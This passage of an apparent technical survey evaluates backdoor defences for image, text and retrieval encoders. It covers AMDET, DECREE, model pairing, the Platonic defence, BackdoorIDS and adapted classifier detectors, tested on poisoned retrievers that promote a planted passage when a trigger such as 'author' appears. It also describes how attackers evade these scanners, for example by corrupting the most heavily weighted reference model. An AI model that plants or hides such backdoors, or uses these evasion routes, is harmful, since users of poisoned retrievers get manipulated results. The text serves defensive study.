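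Wang and colleagues also tested AMDET on backdoored CLIP encoders trained to evade it by keeping the tokens of triggered texts from becoming alike, and it still caught at least 96% of them. However, the published tests of AMDET all appear to come from its own developers. DECREE also did very well in its developers' tests, and its failures emerged mainly when other people tried different attacks.

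### From image-text models to retrievers

AMDET's tests use the kind of backdoor most likely to crowd the embeddings. The attacker trained the encoder to give every triggered text the target's embedding, so the trigger had to suppress the influence of the rest of the text. A backdoor that makes a retriever return the Pavia Cathedral passage whenever a query contains "author" might work similarly, but it could also leave most of the query's meaning intact, as long as the passage still outranks the others.

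In the earlier example with $e_i = 0.7\,t + 0.714\,u_i$, the attacker's document ranks first for every query. If the query's original embedding was $u_i$, its similarity to the new one is 0.714, far from negative, so the attacker's own trigger would fail AMDET's second test. The scanner might still find another vector with a stronger effect, as DECREE probably does with BadEncoder, but such a vector may not exist.

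Backdoors triggered by grammatical mistakes or by a broad topic such as nutrition have no single trigger word to attract attention. The untargeted attack of Xu and colleagues does use a trigger word, but if that word completely suppressed the rest of the query, all triggered queries would have the same embedding and retrieve the same passages. The encoder has to keep some of the differences between queries to send them to different passages.

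## What counts as abnormal when there are no other classes to compare with?

Neural Cleanse compares the trigger it finds for each class with the triggers it finds for the model's other classes. DECREE's search gives only one number per encoder, so there are no others from the same encoder to show whether it is low. The defender has to get a standard from other encoders, from a second model that embeds the same inputs, or from how the encoder treats altered copies of one input.

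### One number per encoder

DECREE flags an encoder as backdoored if the trigger it finds covers less than 10% of the input. This limit worked well on Feng and colleagues' own image encoders, but trigger size varies a lot between clean encoders. The two clean versions of CLIP tested in *Backdoor Unlearning* needed triggers that covered 14.7% and 30.1% of the input. A 12% trigger would be only slightly smaller than normal for the first model but less than half the normal size for the second, and DECREE would classify both as clean.

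A defender could instead collect $n$ clean encoders of the same kind as the suspect and flag the suspect if its trigger is smaller than all of theirs. If the suspect is in fact clean, each of the $n+1$ encoders is equally likely to have the smallest trigger, so the chance of a false alarm is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The chance of a false alarm is 5% with 19 clean encoders for comparison and 1% with 99. A classifier with 43 labels already contains 42 other classes to compare each class with. For a new type of text retriever, the defender might find only two or three similar clean models, which would make the chance of a false alarm 33% or 25%.

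### High similarities in text encoders

What is normal also depends on how a model was trained. In Feng and colleagues' clean image encoder, random photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.22. For E5, one of the two retrievers that Xu and colleagues attacked, the developers report on the model's download page that cosine similarities mostly lie between 0.7 and 1.0. They attribute this to a temperature of 0.01 in the contrastive loss. At such a low temperature, the loss is close to zero once the right document scores slightly higher than the wrong ones, so training does little to push unrelated texts further apart.

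The same reading can therefore mean different things in different models. If unrelated inputs have an average similarity of $b$ and a trigger raises it to $s$, the trigger has closed this share of the gap to perfect similarity:

$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

A trigger that raises the average similarity to 0.9 closes 87% of the gap to 1 if the average started at 0.22, but only half of it if the average started at 0.8, which would be ordinary for E5.

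On such a model, a real backdoor would probably fail AMDET's second test, which requires an embedding to turn by more than 90 degrees. If the attacker's target is the embedding of a real passage, and all real texts have similarities of at least 0.7 to one another, even a perfect backdoor never turns an embedding that far. The defender could first subtract the model's average embedding from every vector, which removes much of what all texts have in common. But the published thresholds would no longer apply, and setting new ones would again require clean models.

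### Natural backdoors

Training that nobody has tampered with can also produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor, called a natural backdoor. Wang and colleagues, who built AMDET, ran its search on OpenAI's official CLIP text encoder and found a vector that overrides the rest of the text. When they combined this vector with various descriptions, an image generator produced nearly the same picture each time. They compare the effect to universal adversarial perturbations.

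AMDET distinguishes planted backdoors from natural ones by measuring how its loss curves around the vector it has found. It computes the loss on a grid by moving the vector in small steps along two perpendicular directions, one of which is the direction in which the loss falls fastest. At each point inside the grid, it computes a two-by-two matrix of second derivatives, which has two eigenvalues. Both are positive where the loss surface curves upwards in every direction, as in a bowl. AMDET classifies the backdoor as planted if at least 80% of the eigenvalues across the grid are positive.

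The loss surface was a smooth, symmetrical bowl in backdoored encoders, but lopsided and irregular in clean ones. Wang and colleagues explain that an attacker has optimised the encoder's response to the trigger, so the vector sits at a minimum of the loss, whereas a vector found in a clean encoder need not. The measured difference is better evidence than this explanation, which is incomplete because AMDET finds its vector by lowering the loss in both cases and should approach a minimum in both.

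The table shows how the required share of positive eigenvalues affected the results on CLIP. The last column is calculated from the other two results, assuming the test had equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders.

| Required share of positive eigenvalues | Backdoored encoders detected | Precision | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 63% | 58% |
| 70% | 100% | 69% | 45% |
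| 80% | 97% | 76% | 31% |
| 90% | 90% | 78% | 25% |

A stricter filter removes many false alarms, but a quarter of the clean encoders still look backdoored at 90%, and by then AMDET misses a tenth of the real backdoors. (AMDET raised fewer false alarms in its main test.)

A natural backdoor can also come from repetition in the training data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, trained a CLIP model on the 2.3 million pairs they could still download from CC3M, a public collection of web images and captions. To find images with unusually isolated embeddings, they measured each image's distance to its 16th nearest neighbour in a random batch of 2,048 and compared it with the same distance for the neighbours themselves.

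Pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption, were among the most isolated. CC3M contains 798 of them, about 0.03% of the collection. They count as isolated despite this repetition because a batch of 2,048 contains fewer than one copy on average, so a copy's neighbours are nearly always unrelated images. An attacker needs even less repetition. In the same study, poisoning 0.01% of the data was enough for a patch backdoor to work on 100% of test images.

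Huang and colleagues then ran an adapted version of Neural Cleanse on their own model and on a public CLIP model trained on CC12M, a larger collection, and report that it recovered the birthday cake trigger from both. When pasted onto ordinary test photographs, the recovered patterns worked on 92.38% of them in the first model and 98.92% in the second. These rates alone are weak evidence of a natural backdoor, since Neural Cleanse can do as well on a clean model, but the repeated picture in the training data strengthens the case.

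A scanner that flags the cake model has found a real weakness, because anyone who discovers the pattern can use it, but the flag doesn't show that anyone planted it. A defender checking whether the model is safe to use may care about both planted and unplanted backdoors, but one checking whether a supplier is honest needs to tell them apart.

Some words change a text model's output because of what they mean. Adding "terrible" to a film review pushes a sentiment classifier towards "negative", so a scanner that searches for trigger words has to exclude such words or it will report them as triggers. A person could quickly write the list of exclusions for two classes, but a retriever needs a separate list for each document. "Cathedral" should move queries towards the passage on Pavia Cathedral and "author" should not, so the scanner needs some measure of how far each word should move a query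 towards each document.

### Pairing two models

A second model can provide a measure of what counts as abnormal. If one of the two models has a backdoor, their embeddings of the same input should be consistent for ordinary inputs and diverge when the trigger is present.

The two embeddings are not directly comparable, because each model has its own arrangement of the space and possibly a different number of dimensions. Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection on Open-Set Classification Tasks*, solved this for face recognition with a linear map. Face recognisers of this type return an embedding, and the system accepts two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are close enough, so it can handle people who were not in the training data. The map turns the embedding $e_{\text{prb}}$ from one model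 (the probe) into an estimate of the other model's embedding $e_{\text{ref}}$, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two:

$$\text{score}(x) = \cos\big(W e_{\text{prb}}(x) + c,\; e_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $W$ and the vector $c$ to raise this score on ordinary faces. It needs no names or other labels. It used about 13,000 images and took a few seconds on one graphics card. The defender then chooses a threshold that rejects a small share of clean images, and treats any image scoring below it as a possible attack.

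For the tests, Unnervik and colleagues trained FaceNet models with and without backdoors. They also used InsightFace, a ready-made model with a different architecture and training data. Each backdoor made the model mistake one particular person wearing the trigger for another particular person. The trigger was either a large checkerboard on the cheek or a small square in the middle of the face. The small square was hard to learn, and only 6 FaceNets trained with it reached the required 80% success rate, compared with 23 for the checkerboard.

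| Clean images rejected | Triggered images missed when a model has a backdoor | Triggered images rejected when both models are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14–91% (average 59%) | 0% |
| 1% | 1–49% (average 22%) | 0–4% |
| 5% | 0–13% (average 4%) | 13–31% |

The last column shows that the two models can disagree even when neither has a backdoor. In that case, up to 31% of the images with a trigger fell below the loosest threshold, probably because a patch on the face makes it harder to recognise and affects the two models differently.

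The miss rate depended heavily on the second model. With the checkerboard and the 1% threshold, pairing a backdoored FaceNet with a clean FaceNet missed 0.6 to 1.5% of triggered images, while pairing it with InsightFace missed 37 to 49%. Two models of the same type agree more closely on clean faces, so the threshold can be stricter. For a retriever, this suggests comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. But if the original already had the backdoor, the fine-tuned version may have inherited it, in which case the two models would agree on triggered queries.

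The defender also can't tell from a low score which model has the backdoor, unless they already trust one of them. But the defender does not need a clean model. When the two FaceNets had different backdoors, the 1% threshold missed 31% of images with the checkerboard and 12% of those with the small square. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to backdoor both models with the same trigger and the same pair of people.

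### The Platonic Representation Defense

In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to several trusted models. They started from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models come to agree on which inputs are similar, even if they are trained separately and by different methods. They measured substantial agreement among eight image encoders and almost none among untrained copies with random weights.

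One method embeds each image with the suspect encoder and two trusted ones, DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP2. Another network takes all three embeddings and outputs a number called the energy, which should be low if they could have come from the same image. This network is trained only on clean images, so the defender needs no example of the trigger. Matched training examples take all three embeddings from one image, while mismatched examples combine the suspect encoder's embedding of one image with the trusted encoders' embeddings of another. If a trigger makes the suspect encoder embed a frog as a truck while the trusted encoders still embed it as a frog, the three embeddings resemble a mismatched example.

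Chen and colleagues prove that, for the best possible energy function $E$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E] \;\ge\; I(Z^{s};\, Z^{r})$$

The right side is the mutual information between the suspect encoder's embedding $Z^s$ and the trusted ones $Z^r$, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The more closely clean encoders agree, the easier mismatches are to detect. The guarantee covers randomly mismatched images, so it applies to a backdoor only if triggered inputs resemble them. An untargeted attack on a retriever may rotate a query's embedding by only 10 or 15 degrees, just enough to miss the right document, which might raise the energy very little.

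A second version of the network replaces a suspicious embedding with one that fits the trusted encoders. On seven backdoors in an image encoder, it reduced the average attack success rate from 99.18% to 3.43% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.60% to 66.49%. On two backdoors in CLIP, it reduced the attack success rate to zero. The replacement draws on two strong encoders that the defender already trusts, so part of the recovered accuracy may come straight from them. A defender with such encoders could often use them instead of the suspect model. The method makes more sense when the suspect model does something the trusted ones can't, or when other software already depends on its embeddings.

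The method also depends on the references being clean. Chen and colleagues tested this with four references, some of which they corrupted on purpose.

| Corrupted references | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One, not SigLIP2 | 0% |
| SigLIP2 only | 26% |
| Two, not including SigLIP2 | 0–0.5% |
| Two, including SigLIP2 | 46–78% |
| Three, not including SigLIP2 | 4% |
| Three, including SigLIP2 | 68–96% |
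| All four | 100% |

The network evidently relied on SigLIP2 more than on the other reference models, so using four gave less protection than four equally weighted models would. An attacker who knew this would need to corrupt only SigLIP2 rather than a majority of the four.

All these results are for images, and Chen and colleagues leave language models to future work. Text retrievers may well agree with one another in a similar way, but how strict the threshold could be would depend on how closely they agree.

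### Comparing an input with itself

DeDe, by Hou and colleagues, is one of two other methods that need no second encoder. It trains a decoder to rebuild an image from fragments of the image and the suspect encoder's embedding of it. If a trigger has made the encoder return the embedding of a truck for a picture of a frog, the rebuilt image will not match the original, and the size of the error reveals the trigger.

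*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an image by measuring how its embedding changes as more of the image is hidden. The method divides the image into 256 squares, hides them one at a time in random order until three quarters are gone, and embeds each version, which makes about 190 embeddings. A clean image loses its content gradually, so its embedding drifts. In a triggered image, the trigger dominates the embedding, so hiding other squares changes almost nothing. Once enough of the trigger is hidden, the embedding jumps to where the remaining content would place it. BackdoorIDS groups the embeddings by density and flags the image if they form more than one cluster.

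| Backdoor | Triggered images caught by BackdoorIDS | Clean images flagged by BackdoorIDS | Triggered images caught by DeDe | Clean images flagged by DeDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 96% | 17% | 89% | 19% |
| The attack from Tao and colleagues | 83% | 19% | 70% | 21% |
| BadCLIP, first architecture | 93% | 28% | 70% | 25% |
| BadCLIP, second architecture | 96% | 26% | 55% | 28% |
| BadVision | 97% | 24% | 7% | 30% |

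Here, DeDe had to train its decoder on images unlike the encoder's training data, which put it at a disadvantage. BackdoorIDS did well even on the attack from Tao and colleagues, which DECREE missed in all ten encoders. Many of the triggered images that BackdoorIDS missed were harmless, since the trigger worked on only 49% of them, compared with 90% of the ones it caught.

Both methods flag many clean images. In these tests 5% of the images had a trigger, so only 15 to 22% of the images that BackdoorIDS flagged were real attacks. The share would be far lower in normal use, where triggers are rarer.

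BackdoorIDS still needs a standard for how large a jump is abnormal. It sets the clustering radius to the average distance between the first five embeddings, multiplied by a constant. Huang and colleagues set this constant to 5 for small encoders and to 50 for CLIP and a larger model built on it, because the first few embeddings of a clean image lie closer together in large models. A defender with a new type of encoder would have to choose the constant again and would need clean inputs to check it.

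One could hide the words of a query in the same way, but queries are short. In "Who is the author of Emma?", removing "author" might cause a jump in a backdoored retriever, but removing "Emma" would probably cause one in any retriever.

### Verdicts on models and verdicts on inputs

Model pairing, the Platonic defence, DeDe and BackdoorIDS test individual inputs, while DECREE and AMDET test the model itself. A defender deciding whether to install a retriever has no triggered queries to test, so the input-level methods can't show in advance that the model is clean. They can only check inputs once the model is in use.

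False alarms also have different consequences for the two methods. If AMDET wrongly flags 13% of clean encoders, the defender rejects about one clean candidate in eight and picks another. If BackdoorIDS flagged 17 to 28% of clean queries, a service with a million queries a day would have to refuse or review at least 170,000 of them.

A method that flags individual inputs can sometimes reveal that the model itself has a backdoor, if the defender runs it on a log of past queries. The trigger words that Li and colleagues used against code search occurred in 6 to 8% of ordinary requests, so about 70 of every 1,000 requests would contain the trigger. If model pairing worked as well on text as it did on faces at the 1% threshold, it would flag about 55 of these and 9 of the others. A person reading the flagged requests would soon notice that most of them shared a word. This check would not find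 a meaningless trigger such as "cf", because ordinary users don't type it.

### Honest fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues argue that if independently trained models agree on what an image means, "disagreement is evidence of manipulation". But people also fine-tune models to change what they do. A hospital may want a retriever that returns documents about multiple sclerosis for "MS", where the original model returned documents about Microsoft. The two models then disagree because the new one is better, and the size of the disagreement doesn't distinguish this improvement from manipulation.

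AMDET's results partly address this objection. All 1,800 of its clean encoders had been through benign fine-tuning, so its false alarm rates already include the effect. AMDET also doesn't flag an encoder for disagreement alone, since the vector it finds has to pass three other tests. However, Wang and colleagues took models trained on image captions and fine-tuned them on more image captions, which is a mild change. Turning a general language model into a medical retriever would alter it much more.

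Model pairing can allow for some differences between the models. If fine-tuning rotated every embedding the same way, the linear map could reverse the rotation exactly. If the models disagree a little on everything, the threshold drops to allow for it, so the method misses more triggers, as happened with InsightFace.

A change limited to one topic is harder to allow for. Suppose 2% of clean queries are medical and fine-tuning has changed only their embeddings. A threshold that rejects 1% of clean queries would then reject half of the medical ones and almost nothing else. Clop and Teglia's backdoor for queries about Alzheimer's disease might look the same to a defender. To tell the two apart, the defender would have to read the results for the rejected queries and check whether they are relevant documents that vary with the question or the same document every time.

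## How do classifier defences perform when adapted to a retriever?

Xu and colleagues built backdoored retrievers that hide the right evidence or promote a passage about Pavia Cathedral, and tested whether existing defences can detect and repair them. They adapted six detection methods built for classifiers and added one designed for ranked results. Each detector gives every query a score, which should separate queries containing the trigger from ordinary ones. All six classifier methods use class labels, so each needed a substitute for them.

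### Where the originals use labels

Activation clustering looks for poisoned examples in a classifier's training data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) argued that a network can give a poisoned example and a genuine one the same label for different reasons. If an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign and labels it "speed limit", the network still picks up features of a stop sign. The method records the last hidden layer's activations for each training example, groups the examples by label, and splits each group into two clusters. In the poisoned classes, more than 99% of the poisoned examples ended up in a different cluster from the genuine ones. Clean classes tended to split into two clusters of similar size, so an unusually small cluster is suspicious.

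Queries have no labels to sort by, so Xu and colleagues pool them all, split the pool into two clusters and treat the smaller one as suspicious. A query scores higher the closer it is to the smaller cluster's centre relative to the larger one's. Because the queries aren't sorted first, the split may follow some ordinary difference between them, such as sport versus geography.

Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, also examines one class at a time in its original form. It finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and measures how far each example lies along it. If $e_i$ is the embedding of query $i$, $\bar e$ the average embedding and $v_1$ that direction, the score is

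$$a_i = \big((e_i-\bar e)^\top v_1\big)^2$$

Within a single poisoned class, the largest difference may well be between poisoned and genuine examples. The adaptation again pools all the queries, which also differ in subject.

The original version of STRIP blends a suspect image with several other images and looks at the classifier's prediction for each blend. A clean image's prediction changes from blend to blend, but a strong trigger keeps producing the target class. STRIP measures this consistency by the entropy of the class probabilities, which is low when the predictions agree.

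For a retriever, Xu and colleagues replace classes with documents. They join the first half of a question to the second halves of other questions, making eight mixtures, and retrieve the top three documents for each. The entropy is

$$H(x) = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d$$

where $p_d$ is document $d$'s share of the 24 results. If all 24 are different, $H$ is 3.18. If one document appears in all eight lists and the other 16 results are different, $H$ falls to 2.48. The score is the distance from the median entropy, so unusually high values also count as suspicious. This test can only work if the trigger is in the first half of the question, because the mixtures leave out the second half.

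RAP, designed for text classifiers, originally trains a word that lowers the classifier's confidence in a chosen label when added to ordinary text, but has much less effect when a trigger is present. The adaptation uses no label or trained word. It inserts eight ordinary words, such as "please" and "context", one at a time and measures how far each moves the query's embedding. The seventh detector, top-K instability, inserts the same words but counts how many of the retrieved documents change, so it never needed classes.

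Neural Cleanse needs a target class to tell its search where to push the inputs. Xu and colleagues use a clean reference model instead. They search for a prefix $u$, an artificial vector that they add to the query like an extra word. Let $D_\theta(x,u)$ be one minus the cosine similarity between query $x$'s embeddings with and without the prefix. Apart from a small term that keeps the vector's length normal, the search maximises the average of

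$$D_{\theta}(x,u) - 0.5\,D_{\theta_0}(x,u)$$

where $\theta$ is the suspect model and $\theta_0$ the clean one. The prefix should therefore move queries much further in the suspect model than in the reference.

The detector then compares the prefix with the vector for each token in a question and uses the highest similarity as the question's score. If the search ends near the vector for "author", questions containing that word score highest. The adapted version of PICCOLO, the scanner for text classifiers, uses the same code.

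### Separation from chance

Xu and colleagues tested the detectors on 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. Thirty of the questions already contained the trigger word "author". They ran clustering, spectral signatures and the two prefix searches 200 times, each time fitting the detector on 128 random questions and testing it on the other 872. The detectors received no information about which questions contained the trigger.

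The score is the distance between the AUROC and 50%, averaged over the runs. A useless detector should score close to 0, and a perfect one scores 50. The last column gives the average AUROC itself for the targeted attack, which promotes the cathedral passage.

| Detector | Separation, untargeted attack | Separation, targeted attack | Average AUROC, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 46.5 | 40.4 | 82% |
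| Top-K instability | 44.6 | 34.0 | 16% |
| Activation clustering | 41.2 | 35.3 | 68% |
| PICCOLO (adapted) | 40.0 | 26.7 | 68% |
| Neural Cleanse (adapted) | 38.2 | 25.0 | 64% |
| STRIP | 20.6 | 22.3 | 72% |
| RAP | 11.4 | 6.3 | 44% |

Five of the seven detectors separated the triggered queries well under the untargeted attack, even though that attack gives them no common destination. Once the pool contains some triggered queries, a detector may be able to identify them without information about their destination.

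A separation of 46.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 96.5% if the detector always ranks the triggered queries higher. As a rough illustration, suppose the scores of triggered and clean queries follow normal distributions with the same spread. A threshold that flags 5% of clean queries would then flag about 25 of the 30 triggered queries and about 49 clean ones. A third of the flagged queries would contain "author", compared with 3% of all queries.

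STRIP was the only detector that did slightly better on the targeted attack than on the untargeted one, probably because retrieving the same promoted passage for every mixture lowers the entropy. The untargeted attack can instead send different mixtures to different passages.

### Why a fixed target did not help Neural Cleanse

The adapted Neural Cleanse did worse on the attack that promotes one passage (a separation of 25.0) than on the attack with no common destination (38.2), even though the original was built to find a trigger that sends all inputs to one class.

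Xu and colleagues give no reason for this, but their search formula may explain it. A prefix scores higher the farther it moves queries, whether or not it moves them all to the same place. The untargeted attack trains the retriever to match each triggered query with one of the passages least similar to it, which is close to training for displacement. The cathedral passage, by contrast, may already be fairly close to some queries. If a query has a similarity of 0.1 to its assigned irrelevant passage and 0.4 to the cathedral passage, moving it all the way to the first gives a displacement of 0.9, and moving it all the way to the second gives 0.6.

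A smaller displacement makes it easier for another prefix to score higher than the trigger in the search. Suppose the trigger moves queries by 0.4 in the suspect model and 0.05 in the reference. Its value in the formula is $0.4 - 0.025 = 0.375$. A prefix that disrupts any encoder, moving queries by 0.8 in both models, has a higher value, $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$, because the factor of 0.5 cancels only half of the displacement common to both models.

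Searches on language models have had a similar problem. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe backdoors that make a language model answer harmful requests when a trigger is present. When they used gradients to search for text that produced this behaviour, they found generic jailbreaks, which make a model ignore its safety training, but never the planted trigger. A method that also used second derivatives recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

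Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender already knows which behaviour to look for. They argue that a search without this knowledge would produce many false alarms, since even an instruction to answer in Spanish works much like a trigger. The adapted Neural Cleanse searches without this knowledge, looking for any large movement that doesn't also occur in the reference model.

Adding a term that rewards a prefix for making different queries' embeddings alike, as DECREE does for images, might help against the targeted attack but not the untargeted one. The evidence for this explanation is limited, because each column of the table appears to come from a single backdoored model, and five other detectors also did worse on the targeted attack. Still, the two prefix searches each scored about 13 points lower on it, compared with about 6 for clustering and spectral signatures.

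### How far the scores can be trusted

With only 30 triggered questions and 970 clean ones, an AUROC of 80% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points by the usual formula. The 200 runs don't reduce this error much, because they all draw on the same 30 triggered questions. Since the measure ignores the sign of the difference, even a useless detector would show a separation of about 4 points on a sample this small. RAP's separation of 6.3 points is therefore hardly distinguishable from chance.

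Ignoring the sign also hides mistakes. A detector with an AUROC of 90% in half the runs and 10% in the other half gets a separation of 40, but a defender who trusted its high scores would be badly wrong in half the runs. If activation clustering had always ranked triggered queries above clean ones on the targeted attack, its average AUROC would have been 85%, not 68%, so about a quarter of its separation must have come from runs in which it ranked them below. The share was about a fifth for Neural Cleanse and a tenth for spectral signatures.

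Top-K instability had an AUROC of 16%, which means that adding a word such as "please" usually changed the results of triggered queries less than those of clean ones, probably because the cathedral passage stayed in the results. A defender could reverse the score and get 84%, but only if they knew to look for unusual stability before seeing any triggered queries.

The Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO scores come from the same code, so they are not independent evidence. The difference between 38.2 and 40.0 comes from separate runs of one method. The adapted RAP leaves out the original's trained word, so its low score is weak evidence of how the original would perform.

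The two prefix searches also need a clean reference model, and Xu and colleagues had a suitable one. With a less closely related reference, ordinary differences between the models would probably make the searches less reliable, for the same reasons as in model pairing.

Finally, the test measures whether a detector separates queries, not whether it can tell a backdoored retriever from a clean one. Xu and colleagues say this, and they give no detector scores for the original retriever. Those scores matter because questions containing "author" are mostly about books and writers, so a clean retriever may also place them close together. Some of the separation could therefore come from the questions' subject rather than from the backdoor.

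A smaller test on TriviaQA gives some reason to suspect this. Only 8 of its 1,000 questions contained the trigger, yet spectral signatures reached a separation of 44.3 on the untargeted attack. A random sample of 128 questions contains none of those 8 about a third of the time. Even if every other run had been perfect, the runs fitted without any triggered questions would need an average separation of about 33 to produce that result. The direction in which ordinary questions vary most must therefore already separate the "author" questions fairly well. Either the backdoor happens to move queries along that direction, or the detector is partly responding to the topic of the questions. Running the detector on the original retriever would help determine which explanation is right.

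Xu and colleagues also found that an attacker can lower most of these detection scores while the attack keeps working.

### Clustering and spectral signatures on code search

Li and colleagues tested two of the same methods on VenomRACG, their backdoor for code search, with very different results. They applied the methods to the code snippets in the collection, not to the queries. The table shows the share of the attacker's snippets that each method flagged, for three trigger words.

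| Trigger word | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| given | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| file | 55% | 0% | 70% |
| get | 75% | 0% | 55% |

Spectral signatures was the best method in the test on queries but found nothing here. One likely reason is that so few items were poisoned. The attacker added only 10 snippets to a collection of about 22,000, or less than 0.05%, whereas 3% of the MuSiQue questions contained the trigger. Ten snippets have little influence on the direction in which 22,000 embeddings vary most.

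The clustering figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Li and colleagues do not report how many clean snippets it flagged. Clustering always divides a collection in two, and if the smaller part contains 45% of the snippets, it will contain about 45% of the attacker's snippets by chance.

Detection rates can be misleading. KillBadCode, which looks for unusual words in code, flagged 55 to 70% of the attacker's snippets but never identified the rare names the attacker had inserted. It had instead flagged harmless words that happened to occur in the same snippets. When Li and colleagues ran it on a clean collection, it flagged exactly the same words.

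### Backdoors learned through contrastive training

The adaptations assume that triggered inputs have different internal representations from clean ones. This holds for many backdoored classifiers but can fail for models trained contrastively. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) compared backdoors in these two kinds of model, using image data.

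The contrastive attacks resemble SSL-Backdoor and CTRL. They put the trigger on 1% of the training images, all of them pictures of the target class. Since no labels connect the trigger with the class, the encoder has to learn the connection from pictures that contain both the trigger and the target object. It therefore learns the backdoor and its normal task together.

A stronger trigger made the attack on a classifier work better until its success rate levelled off at about 100%. The attack on an encoder also improved at first, but it failed when the trigger became so strong that it drowned out the rest of the picture. With one training method, a 5-by-5-pixel patch worked on 57% of images and a 10-by-10-pixel patch on only 0.1%.

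Defences that rely on the trigger standing out did much worse on the contrastive backdoors. The "faint pattern" in the table changes the whole image slightly.

| Defence and trigger | Measure | Backdoored classifier | Contrastive backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, faint pattern | Poisoned images found when isolating 1% of the data | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| SCAn, faint pattern | Poisoned images found with 0.5% false alarms | 63.0% | 28.0% |
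| Neural Cleanse, patch | Anomaly index (flags above 2) | 4.57 | 1.09 |
| Neural Cleanse, faint pattern | Anomaly index (flags above 2) | 1.47 | 0.72 |

Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates training examples whose loss falls unusually fast. A classifier learns a simple trigger sooner than it learns to recognise animals, but the encoders' loss fell at about the same rate on poisoned and clean images. SCAn looks for classes whose embeddings seem to be a mixture of two groups, but in the encoders, the poisoned images lay among genuine pictures of the target class.

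Activation clustering failed even with the correct labels, giving the target class a lower suspicion score than some clean classes. STRIP, run on a classifier built from the encoder, caught 1.1% of triggered images at a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean ones, which is no better than guessing. Neural Cleanse also missed the faint pattern in an ordinary classifier, so contrastive training doesn't explain all of its failures.

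These results seem to conflict with the high scores for clustering and spectral signatures on retrievers, which also learn through contrastive training. The difference may come from the attacker's control over a retriever's training pairs. Xu and colleagues chose which document to pair with each triggered query, and that choice works much like a label, so the retriever can learn the connection between the trigger and the document directly, without relying on the rest of the query.

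The two tests also used different comparison groups. Li, Pang and colleagues found that poisoned images overlapped with genuine images of the target class, whereas the retriever test compared triggered queries with queries on all subjects. Few MuSiQue questions are likely to be about Pavia Cathedral, so few ordinary queries would lie near that passage and overlap with the triggered ones.

The findings on images may apply more directly to a text encoder trained on unlabelled web text containing an attacker's trigger. Li, Pang and colleagues tested only images and left text to future work.

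They also found that triggered images were much closer to one another than the clean images of any class were, even though the triggered images overlapped with the target class. A filter that uses this by removing the densest clusters from the training data caught 96.6% of the poisoned images and wrongly removed 10.2% of the clean ones. After retraining on the remaining images, the trigger worked 13.3% of the time. A stricter filter wrongly removed 0.4% of the clean images and caught 80.1% of the poisoned ones, but the trigger then still worked 43.8% of the time. Someone who has only downloaded a finished encoder can't use this method, because it requires the training data and retraining.

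### Repairing a backdoored retriever

A defender who wants to repair a classifier instead of rejecting it usually uses unlearning, which means adding the recovered trigger to clean images and training the model to give them their correct labels. For a retriever, the equivalent of a correct label is a document that answers the query, so the defender needs pairs of queries and relevant documents as well as a good guess at the trigger. These pairs are harder to obtain than queries alone.

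Xu and colleagues gave the defender 27,500 clean pairs but not the trigger. They tried three repairs on the untargeted and targeted backdoors in E5 with the trigger "author", and measured the F1 of the search agent's answers. Further training on the clean pairs, for 5 to 30 passes, did not help. On HotpotQA, F1 for triggered questions was 25.6 before the repair and at best 25.5 afterwards, while F1 for clean questions was 55.5. Setting the smallest 30% of weights to zero before training on the clean pairs also gave an F1 of 25.5 for triggered questions. On TriviaQA, F1 for triggered questions after these two repairs was still 23 to 24 points below F1 for clean ones.

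One possible reason is that the retriever had little left to learn from the clean pairs. The attacker had also trained it on 27,500 clean pairs, and it already answered clean questions about as well as the original. Contrastive training changes a model very little when the right document already scores highest. If few of the pairs contain "author", the training does almost nothing to correct the model's response to that word.

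The third repair, designed for image classifiers, trains the model to unlearn a trigger chosen by the defender, in the hope that this will also remove the attacker's backdoor. The defender's trigger stopped working completely, but the attacker's did not. F1 for triggered questions on HotpotQA was 28.1 before the repair and 26.0 to 27.5 afterwards.

None of the three repairs uses a trigger that a detector has recovered. If a search found the trigger "author", the defender could add that word to the 27,500 queries and train the retriever to return the original documents. This would be much closer to the repair that works on classifiers, and to InverTune's repair of image-text models. It might well succeed where training on clean pairs failed, but it would depend on finding the trigger, which is the weakest part of the process.

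### Scanners that judge the whole model

No published study appears to test a whole-model backdoor scanner on dense text retrievers. AMDET, by Wang and colleagues, comes fairly close because it scans the text encoders of image-text models. Two other scanners examine general language models such as BERT, which are the starting point for many retrievers.

These scanners look for task-agnostic backdoors. The attacker doesn't know what the victim will use the language model for, so they train it to return a fixed vector whenever the trigger is present. Any classifier the victim builds on the model will then tend to give all triggered texts the same label. *LMSanitator* (2023) reports 92.8% accuracy on 960 models, half of them clean. It found 239 of the 252 backdoors in a set of 42 models, and 11 of the 12 in two models that other researchers had published on Hugging Face.

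*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) searches for the trigger words themselves. It starts with several candidate triggers and uses gradients to estimate which replacement words would improve them. A good set of triggers brings texts with the same trigger close together, moves them away from clean texts, and keeps texts with different triggers apart. The method detected at least 98.3% of the backdoors in tests on 15 language models and nine tasks.

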